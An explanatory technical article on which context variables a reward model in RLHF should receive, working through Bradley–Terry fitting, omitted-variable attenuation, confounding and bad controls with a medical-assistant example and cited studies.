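# Which context variables a reward model should see when learning human preferences

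## How a reward model learns from comparisons and what it is normally shown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An annotator is anyone whose choice between two answers becomes training data, whether a paid rater or a user who clicks on the one they prefer.

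An annotator's choice depends on more than the two texts. The annotator's job, the earlier conversation, the product the answer is meant for, or the year of the rating may also affect it. These are context variables, meaning anything other than the response itself that may affect which response people prefer. Developers have to decide which context variables the reward model receives as input, and that decision affects what it learns.

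### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in the second step and about 31,000 in the third for InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely reused.

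The example throughout is a medical assistant. A user asks it, "Is ibuprofen safe with lisinopril?" (lisinopril is a blood pressure drug), and the policy produces two responses. The detailed one explains how the two drugs interact, which patients are at risk and what to monitor. The plain one says in three sentences that regular use can cause problems and that a pharmacist can suggest an alternative. Clinicians tend to choose the detailed response, while patients tend to choose the plain one.

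To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores, the reward gap:

Pr(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of zero into a probability of 50%, and larger gaps in either direction into probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. In the example, if the reward gap (detailed minus plain) is +2 for clinicians and −1 for patients, then clinicians choose the detailed answer 88% of the time and patients choose it 27% of the time. These reward gaps are invented for illustration.

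The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, on average, over all the recorded comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A raw score of 7 means nothing by itself, because the zero point of the score is arbitrary for each prompt.

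Annotators often say how strongly they prefer a response. Some early projects gave them an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers still reduced those grades to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training. The reward model therefore has to learn the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. When annotators split evenly on a pair of answers, they may all find the answers about equal, or two groups may firmly disagree. The labels look the same in both cases, and the reward model can tell the cases apart only if one of its inputs distinguishes the groups.

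In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) consider the probability, in the data, that people prefer y to y′ given x. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the model's predictions as close as possible to these probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. If some set of scores can reproduce the probabilities, the fit finds it, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Otherwise, the fit returns the closest approximation that the Bradley–Terry form allows. These probabilities depend on what x contains. When x holds only the text of the conversation, the target is the choice probability averaged over all the raters and the times and places in which they rated.

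### From scores to a policy

In the last step the developer trains the policy, π, to earn high scores while staying close to the model it started from, π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the policy could drift towards kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

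This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Consider only the detailed and plain answers, and suppose the starting model gives them equal probability. With the clinicians' gap of +2, the trained policy gives the detailed answer 88% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 0.5. With the patients' gap of −1 and β = 0.5, it gives the detailed answer 12% of the time. An error in the size of a gap therefore changes the policy's behaviour even when the sign is right.

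*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), so the policy also serves as the reward model. It fits the same loss to the same rows of data as a separate reward model would, so it also lacks any context variable missing from those rows.

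### What datasets record and what the reward model receives

People who collect comparisons often know a good deal about each one. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. Each row held the models' names, the full text, the vote, an anonymised user ID, a language tag and a timestamp. The site's successor, LMArena (2025), released 140,000 conversations and marked which votes belong to the same continuous session and in what order they came. A session only roughly identifies a person, though LMArena assumes that the votes in one session generally come from a single user.

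*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* records much more about its raters. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey on their background and on how they wanted AI to behave, then held about 8,000 conversations with language models. Each rating links to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment on the same data, notes that few datasets have what personalised preference learning requires. Even less is public about commercial data. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

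The reward model never receives most of what data collectors know about a comparison. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to the company's TRL training library, defines a preference example by three fields: the prompt (which may be a whole conversation), the chosen response and the rejected response. The format has no field for who made the choice, on what date, or for which product. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's reward models for its Llama 2 chat system likewise took a response and its prompt, including earlier turns, and returned one score.

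The standard format can include some context as text. If the company deploying an assistant has written instructions for it, these can appear at the top of the conversation as a system message, provided that whoever built the dataset kept them. The format does not include the instructions given to annotators. Lambert describes these documents, which buyers and vendors of preference data agree on, as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities, and asks whether professional raters follow them or their own values. The documents shape the raters' choices either way.

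An omitted variable, which some papers call "hidden context", is one that affected the choices but is not an input to the reward model. In 2023, the normal practice was to pool everyone's choices without such variables. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as trained on the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers. Pooling assumes that there are no annotator effects, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

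### What cancels in a comparison

Some annotator effects are harmless, because comparisons remove them. Let c be a context variable that adds the same amount, f(x, c), to the scores of both responses. Then

[ r(x, A) + f(x, c) ] − [ r(x, B) + f(x, c) ] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the probability of choosing A stays where it was. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result in two parts. Reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt imply the same choices, and they also lead to the same optimal policy. The second part follows from the exact solution above: the extra amount multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which drops out when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

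Suppose clinicians score the detailed answer 5 and the plain one 3, while patients, who are worried and find every answer unsatisfying, score them 1 and 2. If the patients were in a better mood and scored them 11 and 12, their choices would stay the same. The patients' score for the detailed answer minus their score for the plain one is −1 in both cases. This difference is all that can be learned about their scores from comparisons, and it is all the policy needs.

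Economists and transport planners have long relied on the same fact. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a textbook chapter on how travellers choose between driving, sharing a car and taking public transport, splits the value of an option into three parts: one that depends on the traveller alone, one that depends on the option alone, and one that depends on both together. The traveller's part is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The joint part can affect it because, for example, a high income may make price matter less, which narrows the gap in value between a cheap option and an expensive one.

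So a context variable matters for a reward model only if it changes which response is better, or by how much. Occupation in the medical example does both. Haste may change only the size of the gap. Clinicians who skim might still favour the detailed answer, but with a gap of 0.5 instead of 2, and choose it 62% of the time instead of 88%. An influence that favours one response, such as which one the screen shows first, does not cancel out of the comparison either.

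Comparisons remove the effect of how harshly an annotator rates, but absolute ratings do not. Suppose two annotators both think a detailed answer is one point better than a plain one on a five-point scale. The harsh annotator would give the detailed answer 3 and the plain answer 2, while the lenient annotator would give them 5 and 4. If asked to compare the answers, both would choose the detailed one. But if the harsh annotator rates only the detailed answer and the lenient annotator rates only the plain one, the plain answer scores higher, 4 to 3.

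Randomly assigning answers to many raters would turn this into noise that averages out, but products seldom do so. One of the most common kinds of feedback from deployed models is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which Hugging Face stores in an "unpaired" format with one response and one true-or-false label. If clinicians press thumbs-down more readily than patients and also receive more of the detailed answers, a reward model fitted to those labels will score detail too low. When one person has rated several responses to the same message, as in PRISM, a developer can avoid the problem by comparing that person's ratings only with each other.

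### Four questions to ask of a context variable

Whether to give the reward model a particular variable depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Did it affect the choices? More exactly, did it move the reward gap? If it did not, leaving it out costs nothing. Occupation moved the gap by three points in the medical example, and a reward model without it must fit a single gap to two groups who want opposite things. Omission can also shrink fitted gaps towards zero, an effect known as attenuation.

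2. Should the reward depend on it? The data cannot settle this. Clinicians and patients need different answers, so there is a good case for letting the score vary with occupation. An annotator at the end of a long shift may pick whichever answer is quicker to read. Tiredness then affects the choices just as occupation does, yet hardly anyone would want an assistant's answers to reflect it.

3. Does the developer know its value when scoring? While the policy is learning, the reward model scores new responses that no annotator has seen, so "the annotator's occupation" has no value at all. The developer can put the user's occupation in its place, if the user has disclosed it, or pick a value, or average the score over several. Each option gives a different reward.

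4. Can the policy change it? A medical assistant cannot turn a patient into a clinician. The conversation so far is less clear-cut. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, prompts come from a fixed dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt, so the history is out of the policy's reach. When developers train over whole conversations, the policy's earlier replies become part of the history on which its later replies are scored. The cancellation result then no longer protects the reward, because it holds only between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons never fixed the level of the score from one history to another, and a policy that can choose its history may learn to steer towards those where the level happens to be high.

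## What a missing variable does to rewards fitted to choices

In linear regression, leaving out a variable biases the estimates only if that variable is correlated with one that stays in. Suppose annotators give each answer a numerical rating, and the true relationship is

rating = a + b₁ · detail + b₂ · clinician + noise

where "detail" measures how detailed the answer is, and "clinician" is 1 for clinicians and 0 for patients. If a developer leaves out occupation and regresses the ratings on detail alone, then with enough data the estimated effect of detail settles at

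b₁ + b₂ · d

where d is the increase in the share of clinicians among an answer's raters with each extra unit of detail. The term b₂ · d is the omitted variable bias: the missing variable's effect times its association with the variable that stayed in. Suppose each unit of detail is worth one point (b₁ = 1), clinicians rate everything two points lower (b₂ = −2), and the share of clinicians rises by 20 percentage points per unit of detail (d = 0.2). The estimate is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is the harsh-rater problem that affects thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

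*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) observes that researchers often reason informally about the direction of the bias from the signs of its two components. Here one component is negative and the other positive, so the estimate of b₁ is too low. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, d is zero and the estimate is right on average, though noisier.

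### Why choices behave differently

Random assignment does not give the same protection when the data are choices. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) restates Yatchew and Griliches's 1985 derivation of this result. The result applies to the logit model, which has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B whenever a hidden quantity Y* is positive, where

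Y* = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e

X₁ is an input to the reward model, such as how much more detailed A is than B. X₂ is a variable missing from its inputs, and e is random noise. We observe only whether Y* was positive. Doubling b₁, b₂ and the noise together would not change any choice, so we cannot infer the scale of Y* from choices. The logit model fixes the scale by convention, setting the standard deviation of the noise to C = π/√3, or about 1.81. A logit coefficient therefore measures an effect relative to the amount of noise.

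Now leave out X₂, and suppose it has no correlation with X₁. Its contribution joins the noise, whose variance rises from C² to C² + b₂² · var(X₂). The model still sets the standard deviation of the noise to C, so it has to shrink everything else in proportion:

fitted b₁ = b₁ / √( 1 + b₂² · var(X₂) / C² )

The denominator exceeds 1 whenever X₂ matters at all, so the fitted coefficient is always too close to zero, an effect called attenuation. Linear regression avoids this because the amount of noise can be estimated from the ratings.

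Gilbert and Miratrix, in *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression*, simulated a randomised trial with 100,000 subjects. The treatment had a true effect of 1, and a second variable, unrelated to the treatment, had a coefficient of 2. Dropping the second variable lowered the treatment's logit coefficient from 1.01 to 0.62, while the coefficient from a linear regression on the underlying continuous outcome stayed at 1.00. Medical statisticians met the same problem in randomised experiments, and Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, traces that separate literature to a 1984 paper by Gail and colleagues. Sending pairs of answers to annotators at random therefore does not prevent attenuation in a reward model.

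The formula is only approximate, because logistic noise plus another variable no longer has a logistic distribution. Cramer's 2006 paper checks it by simulation. Each simulated dataset had 3,000 choices, with both coefficients equal to 1 and with X₁, X₂ and the noise each having a variance of 3.29. The formula then predicts a fitted coefficient of about 0.7. These are the averages over 100 datasets:

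| Distribution of the omitted variable | Fitted coefficient (true value 1) | Average effect on the choice probability, variable included | Average effect, variable omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.695 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.687 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Logistic | 0.680 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Binary, split 20/80 | 0.677 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Normal | 0.664 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
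| Binary, split 50/50 | 0.606 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The coefficient falls by 30% to 40%, but the average effect of X₁ on the probability of choosing A barely changes. With smaller coefficients, the predicted probabilities are closer to 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest, so a given change in Y* shifts the probability by more. Wooldridge had already proved that the smaller coefficient and the steeper slope cancel exactly in the probit model, which assumes normal noise, when the omitted variable is also normal. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, warn that there is no reason they should always cancel.

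An economist who wants to know how a price rise affects the probability of a purchase can therefore often tolerate attenuation. It is a bigger concern for a developer training a policy, because the policy's probability for a response depends on e^(r/β), where r is the attenuated score.

### From coefficients to reward gaps

For a single pair of responses, what matters is how the reward gap varies across annotators. Let m be the mean gap and V its variance. The formula becomes

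fitted gap ≈ m / √( 1 + V / 3.29 )

In the medical example, clinicians (gap of +2) choose the detailed answer 88.1% of the time, and patients (gap of −1) choose it 26.9% of the time. If half of the annotators are clinicians, the pooled rate is 57.5%. A reward model that isn't given the annotator's occupation reproduces that rate with a gap of ln(0.575/0.425) = 0.30. This is 40% smaller than the mean of the two groups' gaps, which is 0.5.

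Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that the underlying reason is that the average of several logistic functions is not the logistic function of the average. The clinicians' gap of 2 raises their choice rate 38 points above 50%, or 19 points per unit of reward. The patients' gap of 1 lowers theirs 23 points below 50%. Choice rates level off as they approach 100%, so each unit of a strong preference changes the pooled rate less. The formula predicts a gap of 0.39 here, since V is 1.5² = 2.25. The true gap is lower because the omitted variable is binary with an even split, which was also the worst case in Cramer's simulations.

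If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.5, the pooled gap leads to a policy that gives the detailed answer 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the mean gap. Neither policy suits both groups, but a developer who wants one policy for everyone might reasonably aim for the mean, which pooled training misses. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes existing reward-learning pipelines as learning an average utility while ignoring differences between users, and warns of perverse effects on model behaviour.

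The usual test of a reward model would not reveal this shrinkage. Developers mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people prefer. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so multiplying every gap by 0.664 doesn't change it. But the smaller gaps keep the policy closer to the starting model. Since e^(0.664r/β) is approximately e^(r/(1.5β)), the shrinkage has the same effect as making the penalty for leaving the starting model about 1.5 times stronger.

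Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives similar scores to the responses the policy tends to produce. They measure the separation between responses by the variance of their scores, and multiplying every score by 0.664 would cut that variance to 44% of its former value. They also point out that developers commonly normalise rewards before training, which undoes any uniform shrinkage. Choosing a smaller β undoes it too. Ordinary tuning can therefore fix uniform shrinkage, possibly without anyone noticing it.

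Attenuation that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to fix. Suppose every annotator prefers the better answer to one prompt by exactly 1. On another prompt the mean gap is also 1, but individual gaps have a variance of 3.29. The fitted gaps are then 1 and about 0.66. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the better answer 88% of the time on the first prompt and 79% on the second. No single β would give 88% on both. GRPO, a widely used training method, divides scores by their spread among the sampled responses to the same prompt, which evens out differences between prompts but leaves any distortion among the answers to one prompt.

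Real reward models do not follow this prediction closely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. One version learned from the majority choice for each pair and another from every individual label. The paper then measured the average probability each version gave its preferred response on unseen pairs. Where annotators largely agreed, this probability fell from 0.786 with majority labels to 0.669 with all labels. Where they diverged, it fell from 0.798 to 0.663. Including the dissenting votes therefore shrank the reward gaps by nearly the same amount on both kinds of pair. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the averages with all labels were 0.718 where annotators largely agreed and 0.678 where they diverged, a modest difference in the expected direction.

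The likely explanation is that the formula describes an ideal fit to pooled choices, in which the reward model has learned the correct choice rate for each pair. These reward models had to predict from the text alone whether an unseen pair would divide people, and they mostly could not. With limited data, a reward model may spread the shrinkage across all prompts and remain too confident on the divisive ones.

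### Three cases

The effect of omitting a variable depends on whether the variable changes the reward gap and, if so, whether it is correlated with the remaining inputs.

A variable that cancels out of the comparison, as an annotator's mood may do, leaves V at zero and the fitted gap unaffected.

The reward gap between two responses depends on the rater's occupation. If a developer sends every prompt to the same mix of clinicians and patients, occupation is uncorrelated with the prompts and responses, and leaving it out causes attenuation. In the medical example, adding occupation replaces the single gap of 0.30 with gaps of +2 and −1, whose mean is 0.5. The rise from 0.30 to 0.5 is entirely a change of scale.

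If clinicians mostly judge prompts written in technical language, the reward model can partly infer occupation from the wording. It may then learn that technical wording calls for detail, when the real cause was the raters' occupation. Occupation is then a confounder, a variable that affects both what gets rated and how people rate it. The resulting bias can inflate a gap, shrink it or change its sign, and it occurs in addition to attenuation.

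These two effects can cancel out. Karlson and colleagues constructed an example with 2,000 simulated observations in which a variable z was correlated with the variable of interest, x, and also affected the outcome. Confounding by z accounted for 46.5% of the apparent effect of x, yet adding z to the model left the coefficient of x almost unchanged. Controlling for z removed the confounding, which lowered the coefficient, but also reduced the noise, which raised it by about the same amount. Such a small change would normally suggest that z was not a confounder.

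They separate the two effects by fitting an extra model. First they regress z on x and keep the residual, the part of z that x cannot predict. A model with x and this residual has the same amount of noise as the model with x and z, so its coefficients are on the same scale. But the residual is uncorrelated with x, so including it removes none of the confounding. In the example, the coefficient of x was 0.475 with the residual and 0.254 with z itself, and the difference is due to confounding alone. A developer who adds a context variable to a reward model and sees no change in the gaps would need a similar comparison before concluding that the variable did not matter.

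### How strong a missing variable must be to reverse a ranking

In linear regression, an estimate changes sign when the bias b₂ · d is larger in magnitude than b₁ and has the opposite sign. Even a variable with a large effect on ratings cannot reverse the sign if it is nearly unrelated to the answers' properties. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* describes a test that Cinelli and Hazlett based on this relationship in 2020. They calculate how much of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome a hidden confounder would have to explain to eliminate the result. A researcher can then judge whether so strong a confounder is plausible.

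With choices between two responses, a missing variable that is uncorrelated with the inputs often cannot reverse the ranking at any strength. Suppose individual gaps spread symmetrically around a positive mean m, so that for every annotator with a gap of m + u there is another with m − u. Their probabilities of choosing the better response always add up to more than 1:

σ(m + u) + σ(m − u) > 1 whenever m > 0

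The pooled rate is therefore above 50%, and the fitted gap is positive no matter how much people disagree. The even split of clinicians and patients is symmetric in this sense, so pooling could shrink their mean gap but not reverse it. The gap can reverse only if the population is asymmetric, such as when a few people have strong preferences and many have mild opposing ones.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a bound on how far such a reversal can go. They put each person's utility for a response between 0 and 1 and convert differences in utility into reward gaps with a multiplier B, so B is the largest gap that any one person can have. If response A wins at least half of its comparisons with response B′, then the average utility of B′ is at most

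(B/2) · (1 + e^(−B)) / (1 − e^(−B))

times that of A. When no individual gap exceeds 1, this factor is 1.08, so the losing response can be better on average by at most 8%. The factor is 1.31 for gaps of up to 2 and 2.53 for gaps of up to 5. Serious reversals between two responses therefore require some people to have preferences strong enough to make their choices almost certain.

A third response makes reversal easier, because one set of scores has to fit all three pairs. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers annotators' attention to the difference between two responses as a missing variable that can vary between pairs. If attention is the same for every pair, it multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor and preserves the ranking. If it varies, the ranking can be wrong even when most annotators choose correctly on every pair.

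In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see why B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. In one version, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better response in every pair, but A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 64% because it beats C so often. When the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a higher reward than A.

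More votes in the same proportions would not help, but if annotators compared A with B twice as often as they compared the other pairs, the fit would put A first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choice probabilities, the fitted reward depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

An experiment by Shirali and colleagues suggests how common reversals might be. They relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons with the choices of three simulated user types, who liked long, short and medium-length text. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. It ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward of the three types. Training on labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. Some of the other 10.4% were ordinary learning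 errors, so pooling reversed at most roughly 10% of pairs in this experiment, even though two of the types had opposite tastes. The users were simulated and differed only in their taste for length, so the share in real data could be quite different.

### When leaving a variable out does no harm

Besides variables that cancel out, a developer can safely omit one that changes the gap only slightly and has little correlation with the inputs. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so pooling small gaps gives a value close to their mean. If the clinicians' gap were +0.5 and the patients' −0.25, a quarter of the original values, the pooled gap would be 0.121, about 3% below the mean of 0.125. With the original gaps, the shortfall is 40%.

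Omitting a variable can also be harmless because of how the developer uses the scores. If the only task is to pick the better of two responses, shrinking the reward gap does not matter as long as its sign is right. If the aim is to predict how a similar mix of people would vote, the pooled choice rate is what the developer needs. If the missing variable shrinks all gaps by about the same factor, normalising the rewards or lowering β compensates.

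Ordinary preference data make it hard to tell which situation applies. A choice rate of 57.5% could reflect a mild shared preference, a firm disagreement, or one of Xing's hidden differences, where the gap is large but most people failed to notice it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class covering most practical learning methods can consistently recover the variance of the gaps from anonymous choices.

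Linking two choices by the same person is enough to change this. Suppose each annotator judged the detailed and plain answers twice, independently. If all of them had a gap of 0.30, 33% would choose the detailed answer both times. If half were clinicians and half patients, 42% would. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate the variance without knowing anything else about the annotators. A developer who stores a pseudonymous annotator ID with each choice can therefore measure how much hidden disagreement there is before deciding which variables to collect.

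## What a wrongly added variable does

Some variables make the learned reward worse when they are given to the reward model, even if they are accurate and predict people's choices well. Econometricians call such a variable a bad control, because adding it makes the estimated effect of the response less accurate. Recording everything about each comparison and giving it all to the reward model is therefore not a reliable way to fix the distortion caused by missing variables.

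### Reading a causal diagram

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, sort variables into good, bad and neutral controls by drawing diagrams in which arrows point from causes to effects. They want to know the effect of a treatment on an outcome. For a reward model, the treatment is a property of the response, such as how detailed it is, and the outcome is the annotator's rating or choice. The harsh clinicians who see more of the detailed answers look like this:

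detail ← occupation → rating

Cinelli and colleagues call this route from detail to ratings, through their common cause, a back-door path. Controlling for occupation, by comparing answers only among raters with the same occupation, blocks the path, so occupation is a good control.

When two arrows meet at a variable, that variable is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Looking only at cases where it has a particular value instead creates a relationship between the causes that did not exist before. Suppose a hospital ward admits only people who have a broken leg or pneumonia. The two conditions may be unrelated in the town, but on the ward, anyone without a broken leg has pneumonia.

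Researchers often assume that any variable whose value was settled before the treatment is safe to add. Cinelli and colleagues give a counterexample, which in the medical setting could look like this:

detail ← hospital → uses the app ← age → rating

Suppose one hospital runs a version of the assistant that gives detailed answers and encourages patients to install the app. Another runs a version that gives plain answers and never mentions the app. Younger patients install apps more readily and also give higher ratings. If the developer adds app use as an input, the reward model in effect compares app users with each other. App users from the second hospital are unusually young, because few older patients there installed the app unprompted, so plain answers appear to earn higher ratings. Without app use as an input, detail and age are unrelated and the estimate is correct.

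### A consequence of the response

Users who like an answer often write something like "thanks, that helps" in their next message. A developer with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore add the next message to the reward model's input:

response → satisfaction → rating
satisfaction → next message

Suppose the detailed answer satisfies 80% of users and the plain one 50%. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 90% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. The detailed answer then gets a thumbs-up 76% of the time and the plain one 55%, so the reward gap is 0.95 in log-odds.

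Now suppose users write thanks if and only if they are satisfied. Among users who wrote thanks, both answers have a 90% approval rate, and among the rest both have 20%. Once the reward model has the next message, knowing which answer the user received doesn't improve its prediction of approval, so the fitted gap between the answers is zero. Cinelli and colleagues explain that controlling for an effect of a mediator (here, satisfaction) partly controls for the mediator, and so blocks some of the effect the analyst wanted to measure. In this example it blocks the whole effect because thanks track satisfaction perfectly.

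Adding the next message raises accuracy on held-out data, the ratings kept out of training. If both answers are equally common, a reward model without the next message does best by always predicting a thumbs-up, which is right 65.5% of the time. With the next message, it is right 86.5% of the time. But when the reward model scores a new response from the policy, there is no next message yet. If the developer leaves the field empty or fills it with the same text each time, the two answers get the same score, so training does not push the policy towards the one that satisfies more people.

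Side-by-side comparisons have a version of the same problem. The user usually continues the conversation from the answer they picked, so the choice itself shapes the next message:

response → choice → next message

A user who writes "I'll ask my pharmacist" has probably just picked the plain answer, which mentioned a pharmacist. The reward model can infer the label from the message instead of learning what made the answer better. Cinelli and colleagues note one exception for variables that the outcome affects. If the response has no effect on the choice, adjusting for such a variable leaves the estimate at zero, so the variable can still be used in a test of whether there is any effect.

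### A filter on which conversations to keep

A developer can add a bad control without adding an input, by filtering the data. Keeping only conversations that continued past the first answer looks like a sensible way to remove careless users. But the answer affects whether people continue, and so does their curiosity:

detail → continued ← curiosity → rating

Suppose half the users are curious and half are in a hurry. Curious users press thumbs-up 80% of the time and hurried users 40%, whether they get the plain answer or the detailed one, so both answers average 60% and the true gap between them is zero. Curious users continue 80% of the time after either answer. Hurried users continue 60% of the time after the plain answer but only 10% of the time after the detailed one, which takes longer to read.

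After filtering, curious users account for 89% of the conversations with the detailed answer and 57% of those with the plain answer. The approval rates become 76% for the detailed answer and 63% for the plain one. A reward model trained on the filtered data would learn to reward detail, although detail did not affect anyone's rating.

Side-by-side comparisons would remove this error, since a rater's general generosity cancels between two responses, but they would not remove differences in taste. If curious people also prefer detail more strongly, the filter leaves too many of them in the data, and the fitted gap reflects the preferences of people who keep chatting.

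### A variable that predicts only which response appears

Suppose the medical app randomly sends each user to a model that writes long answers or to one that writes short answers. The routing affects how much detail people see, and it affects their ratings in no other way. Adding it to the reward model seems harmless. It is harmless for bias if nothing else connects detail with ratings, though it can make the estimate less precise. But suppose the severity of the user's illness does connect them, and the developer has no record of it:

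routing → detail ← severity → rating
detail → rating

Each extra unit of detail truly adds one point to the rating. Each unit of severity makes answers one unit more detailed, since serious cases need more explanation. It also lowers the rating by one point, since very ill people are less happy. Detail has a total variance of 1, with 60% due to routing, 20% to severity and the rest to chance. A linear regression of ratings on detail estimates the effect of detail as 0.8, because severity biases the estimate by −0.2.

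If the developer adds routing as an input, the regression uses only the variation in detail that routing does not explain. Severity causes half of that remaining variation, compared with a fifth of the total. The bias grows to −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5, and the estimated effect falls to 0.5. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

Routing is still worth recording. Because it is random, the users of the two models are equally ill on average. Dividing the difference in their average ratings by the difference in average detail therefore gives the correct effect of 1. Econometricians call a variable used this way an instrument. Controlling for routing removes the only part of the variation in detail that is unrelated to severity.

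### A label that stands in for quality

The name of the model that wrote a response often predicts whether people will like it. Annotators usually do not see the name, so it can affect their choice only through the text:

model name → response → choice

If the reward model had unlimited data and could judge every quality of the text, the name of the model that wrote a response would add nothing. In practice, it is easier to learn that one model's answers usually win than to check whether an answer about drug interactions is correct. The reward model can then attribute to the name some of the reward that should go to correctness. During policy training, every response has the same author, so the reward attributed to the name cancels out when responses are compared, and the policy never learns from it.

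Leaving out the name does not fully solve this, because models have recognisable styles. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that authorship still strongly influenced reward models whose input was only the conversation and the response.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, both also used in research on personalised reward models. In PRISM, 1,396 people in 38 countries wrote their own prompts. After their first message, they saw up to four responses, drawn from a pool of 21 language models, and scored each from 1 to 100. The model with the best score then wrote two responses at every later turn. Community Alignment, which Lily Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, covers 3,196 people in five countries. Participants picked the best of four responses from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled to make the responses' stances more varied.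 Verhoeven and colleagues kept a balanced English-language subset, with about 770 people in India and the United States. In total, they had 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment.

For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept each person's pairs together, so a reward model tested on someone's choices had never trained on that person's other choices. They then computed, for each pair:

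memorisation = (average probability given to the chosen response when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was not)

If the averages were 0.90 and 0.55, memorisation would be 0.35. A high value means the reward model gets the pair right mainly because it has seen the answer.

To find out which pairs need memorising, they labelled every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' records about users and models. A small neural network predicted memorisation from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. It explained 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

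In PRISM, the strongest determinant was which models had written the two responses. The reward models favoured responses from broadly the same models that people did. When someone had rejected a response from a usually popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on the pair if it had been in the training data, and much worse if it had not. They had learned which models' responses people usually preferred and memorised the exceptions in the training data.

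The reward models also did substantially worse, especially on training pairs, when one model had written both responses. That matters for RLHF because all the responses in policy training come from one model. Some of the drop may occur because PRISM's same-model pairs come largely from later turns, where the two responses may be more alike.

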